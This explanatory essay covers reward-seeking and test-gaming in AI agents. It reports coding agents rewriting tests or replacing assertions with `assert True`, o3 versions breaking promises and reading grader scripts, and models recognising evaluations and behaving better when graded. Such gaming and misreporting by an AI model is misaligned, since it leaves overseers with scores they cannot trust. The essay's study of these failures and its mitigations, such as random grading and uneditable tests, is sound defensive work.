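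Soubki and colleagues produced much the same effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the four answers. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong hint in a separate evaluation. A model that was better at arithmetic would presumably have gained less from the hints.

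A trait that never appears in the replies can't spread this way, so its starting frequency matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts what training will do from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A team that trains its own model could use such predictions to decide which unrewarded traits to watch.

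### Agents that change the test

In selection, people or a training procedure do the choosing, but an agent can also act on the check directly during a single task. Mugrage's coding tool rewrote a test, and Ford's agent replaced a failing assertion with `assert True`. Both tests then passed, but they were no longer the tests their teams had written.

Mezzalira argues that engineers can't simply eliminate this, because agents are useful partly for finding solutions people wouldn't think of, and replacing the assertion is one of those. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers or playing down problems in their work. Redwood calls the underlying motivations "fitness-seeking", meaning they centre on doing well in training and evaluation.

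### Siding with the grader

It is hard to tell whether a model has such a motivation by watching it work. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to please the developers do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed:

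1. They generated thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one thing, such as double quotation marks in code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

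If the first copy uses them more, the model is siding with the grader. The documents have to set two parties against each other because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise that as a test. To compare rates of different sizes, they used the difference in log-odds,

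ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates in the two copies.

They first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target for each, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. The gap changed less in the pairings without the grader, so training had not just made the model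 more responsive to documents in general.

The researchers also tested more serious behavior than the use of quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
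| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both columns, the documents described the leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The late version's 9% would look reassuring in an ordinary honesty test, but that figure depended heavily on what the model believed about the grader.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also weaker and less certain in two of the four main coding evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a course project that tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The project did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model side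 with its grader, but it doesn't always.

### Why varied training may make this worse

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one environment usually fails in others, so one would expect varied training to help, but working out what the grader rewards can work in every environment.

A crude calculation shows why. Suppose that training rewards a strategy 1,000 times if it works everywhere, and that each reward multiplies the strategy's weight by 1.02. At the start, pleasing the grader has a millionth of the weight of an ordinary trick that works in one environment. If there is only one environment, both grow equally and the ratio stays at one in a million. If the 1,000 rewards are spread over ten environments, each local trick gets only 100 of them. The ratio becomes

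10⁻⁶ × 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ / 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55,

so pleasing the grader now outweighs each local trick. In the more careful toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Researchers may soon be able to test such arguments on real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in training.

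Doing the task honestly also works everywhere, so variety could equally favour honesty. Researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, to a broader programme, and the model improved on dozens of independent evaluations, including ones for deception and reward hacking. The outcome probably depends heavily on how often the grader is wrong, because when it rewards a bad answer, a model that tracks the grader gets the reward and an honest one doesn't.

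### Recognising a test

To mislead the shop by behaving better when graded, an agent must sometimes recognise that it is being graded. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. Højmark and colleagues summarise further evidence from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was representing a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

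That evidence comes from training and laboratory evaluations, and noticing a grader there isn't quite the same as telling a shop's test complaints from real ones. But an agent might still be able to tell them apart, because test complaints are often tidier than real ones and may reuse the same few names and order numbers.

How much this matters depends on two differences. Let a be the agent's success rate on messages it treats as tests, and b its rate on messages it treats as real. Let u be the share of test messages that it treats as tests, and v the share of real messages that it mistakes for tests. If the messages are otherwise alike, the test score exceeds the real success rate by

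(a − b) × (u − v).

With a = 97%, b = 90%, u = 80% and v = 10%, the agent scores 95.6% in the test but gets only 90.7% of real cases right, so it passes the test but falls short of the shop's 95% target in real use. This gap disappears if the agent behaves the same whether or not it classifies a case as a test (a = b), or if it can't tell tests from real cases (u = v). The shop can't easily make the agent behave the same, but it can make the tests indistinguishable from real cases.

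### Grading real conversations

The shop can grade a random sample of finished conversations. The agent can't treat the sampled conversations differently from the others, because the shop chooses them after the agent has replied. This makes u equal to v and restores the independence premise for the conversations the shop samples from.

Customers have already received any bad replies by then, so this can't replace tests before a release. The shop can replay real opening messages to a new version or release it to a few customers first. Replays are limited because nobody knows how a customer would have answered a different reply.

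An agent that assumes every conversation is graded may behave well only because of that assumption. The sample would still correctly measure what customers get, but the result would hold only while the agent expected to be graded. Random sampling also doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. If staff tend to approve polite but misleading replies, and the shop tunes its prompt on their grades, the tuning will select for such replies.

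### Keeping some checks out of the tuning

A team can tune its prompts on one set of cases and hold back another. If the shop runs the best-scoring of its 100 prompts on 50 new complaints, it should expect about 40 correct answers instead of 46, and 40 reflects the prompt's true accuracy. This fully restores the premise for errors caused by luck, as long as the team uses the new set only once.

The held-out set stops working if the shop keeps reusing it. Suppose the shop releases a prompt only if it gets at least 45 of the 50 held-out cases right. A prompt with a true success rate of 80% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the shop tests 20 such prompts in turn, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, so the shop is now using the held-out set to select prompts too.

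New cases graded by the old criteria won't reveal a gap in those criteria, so the team needs a different kind of check to find one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that raised a model's scores on safety benchmarks, which meant selecting methods directly on a measure. The best methods also reduced the targeted failures on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with long simulated conversations, and in larger models. Selecting on a check therefore doesn't always produce something that does well only on that check, but the researchers needed other checks to find that out.

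If the agent recognises a different check as a test, using that check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model that adjusts its behaviour to satisfy each grader may do well on every check.

### Tests the agent can't edit

The team can use permissions to keep a test out of the agent's reach, as Mugrage wanted, and can guarantee this whatever the model tries, as it can with the €200 limit. The team should also withhold the grading script, since Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 looked for or read the grader in up to a third of runs in some evaluations.

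Preventing an agent from changing a check is nearly enough when the check enforces a rule about structure, because compiled code doesn't react to being read. It also protects a behavioural test from being edited, but the agent can still write code that satisfies the test's assertion and nothing else.

In the Thoughtworks podcast, Ford said that architects and developers should own fitness functions jointly. He also suggested that once a team has defined its objective measures, a language model can help generate its own guardrails. That saves work, but a model that misunderstands a requirement may build the misunderstanding into both the program and its test. A person should at least approve the test before the agent starts on the program.

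### Revising the checks

Parsons says in the same podcast that a team doesn't have an evolutionary architecture unless it evolves its fitness functions. She has in mind revisions prompted by better technology, new regulations and changing customer expectations. Ford adds that the revisions are rare and not much of a burden.

Faults that the checks miss will be more frequent if the team uses the checks to choose between versions of the agent, because each round of tuning favours whatever the current checks miss. When the shop discovers promised refunds that never went out, it has to add a comparison with the payment records. There is some evidence that adding a check works for faults that people have identified. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that changes to the reward accurately predicted which misbehaviour training would suppress.

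But a revision closes only the gap that somebody found, so it reduces the problem without restoring the premise. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a fault may teach a model only that graders penalise the fault in certain settings. So if the shop adds the payment comparison to the checks it tunes on, it also needs to look for missing refunds elsewhere, such as in a random sample of real conversations whose grades it never uses to revise the prompt.
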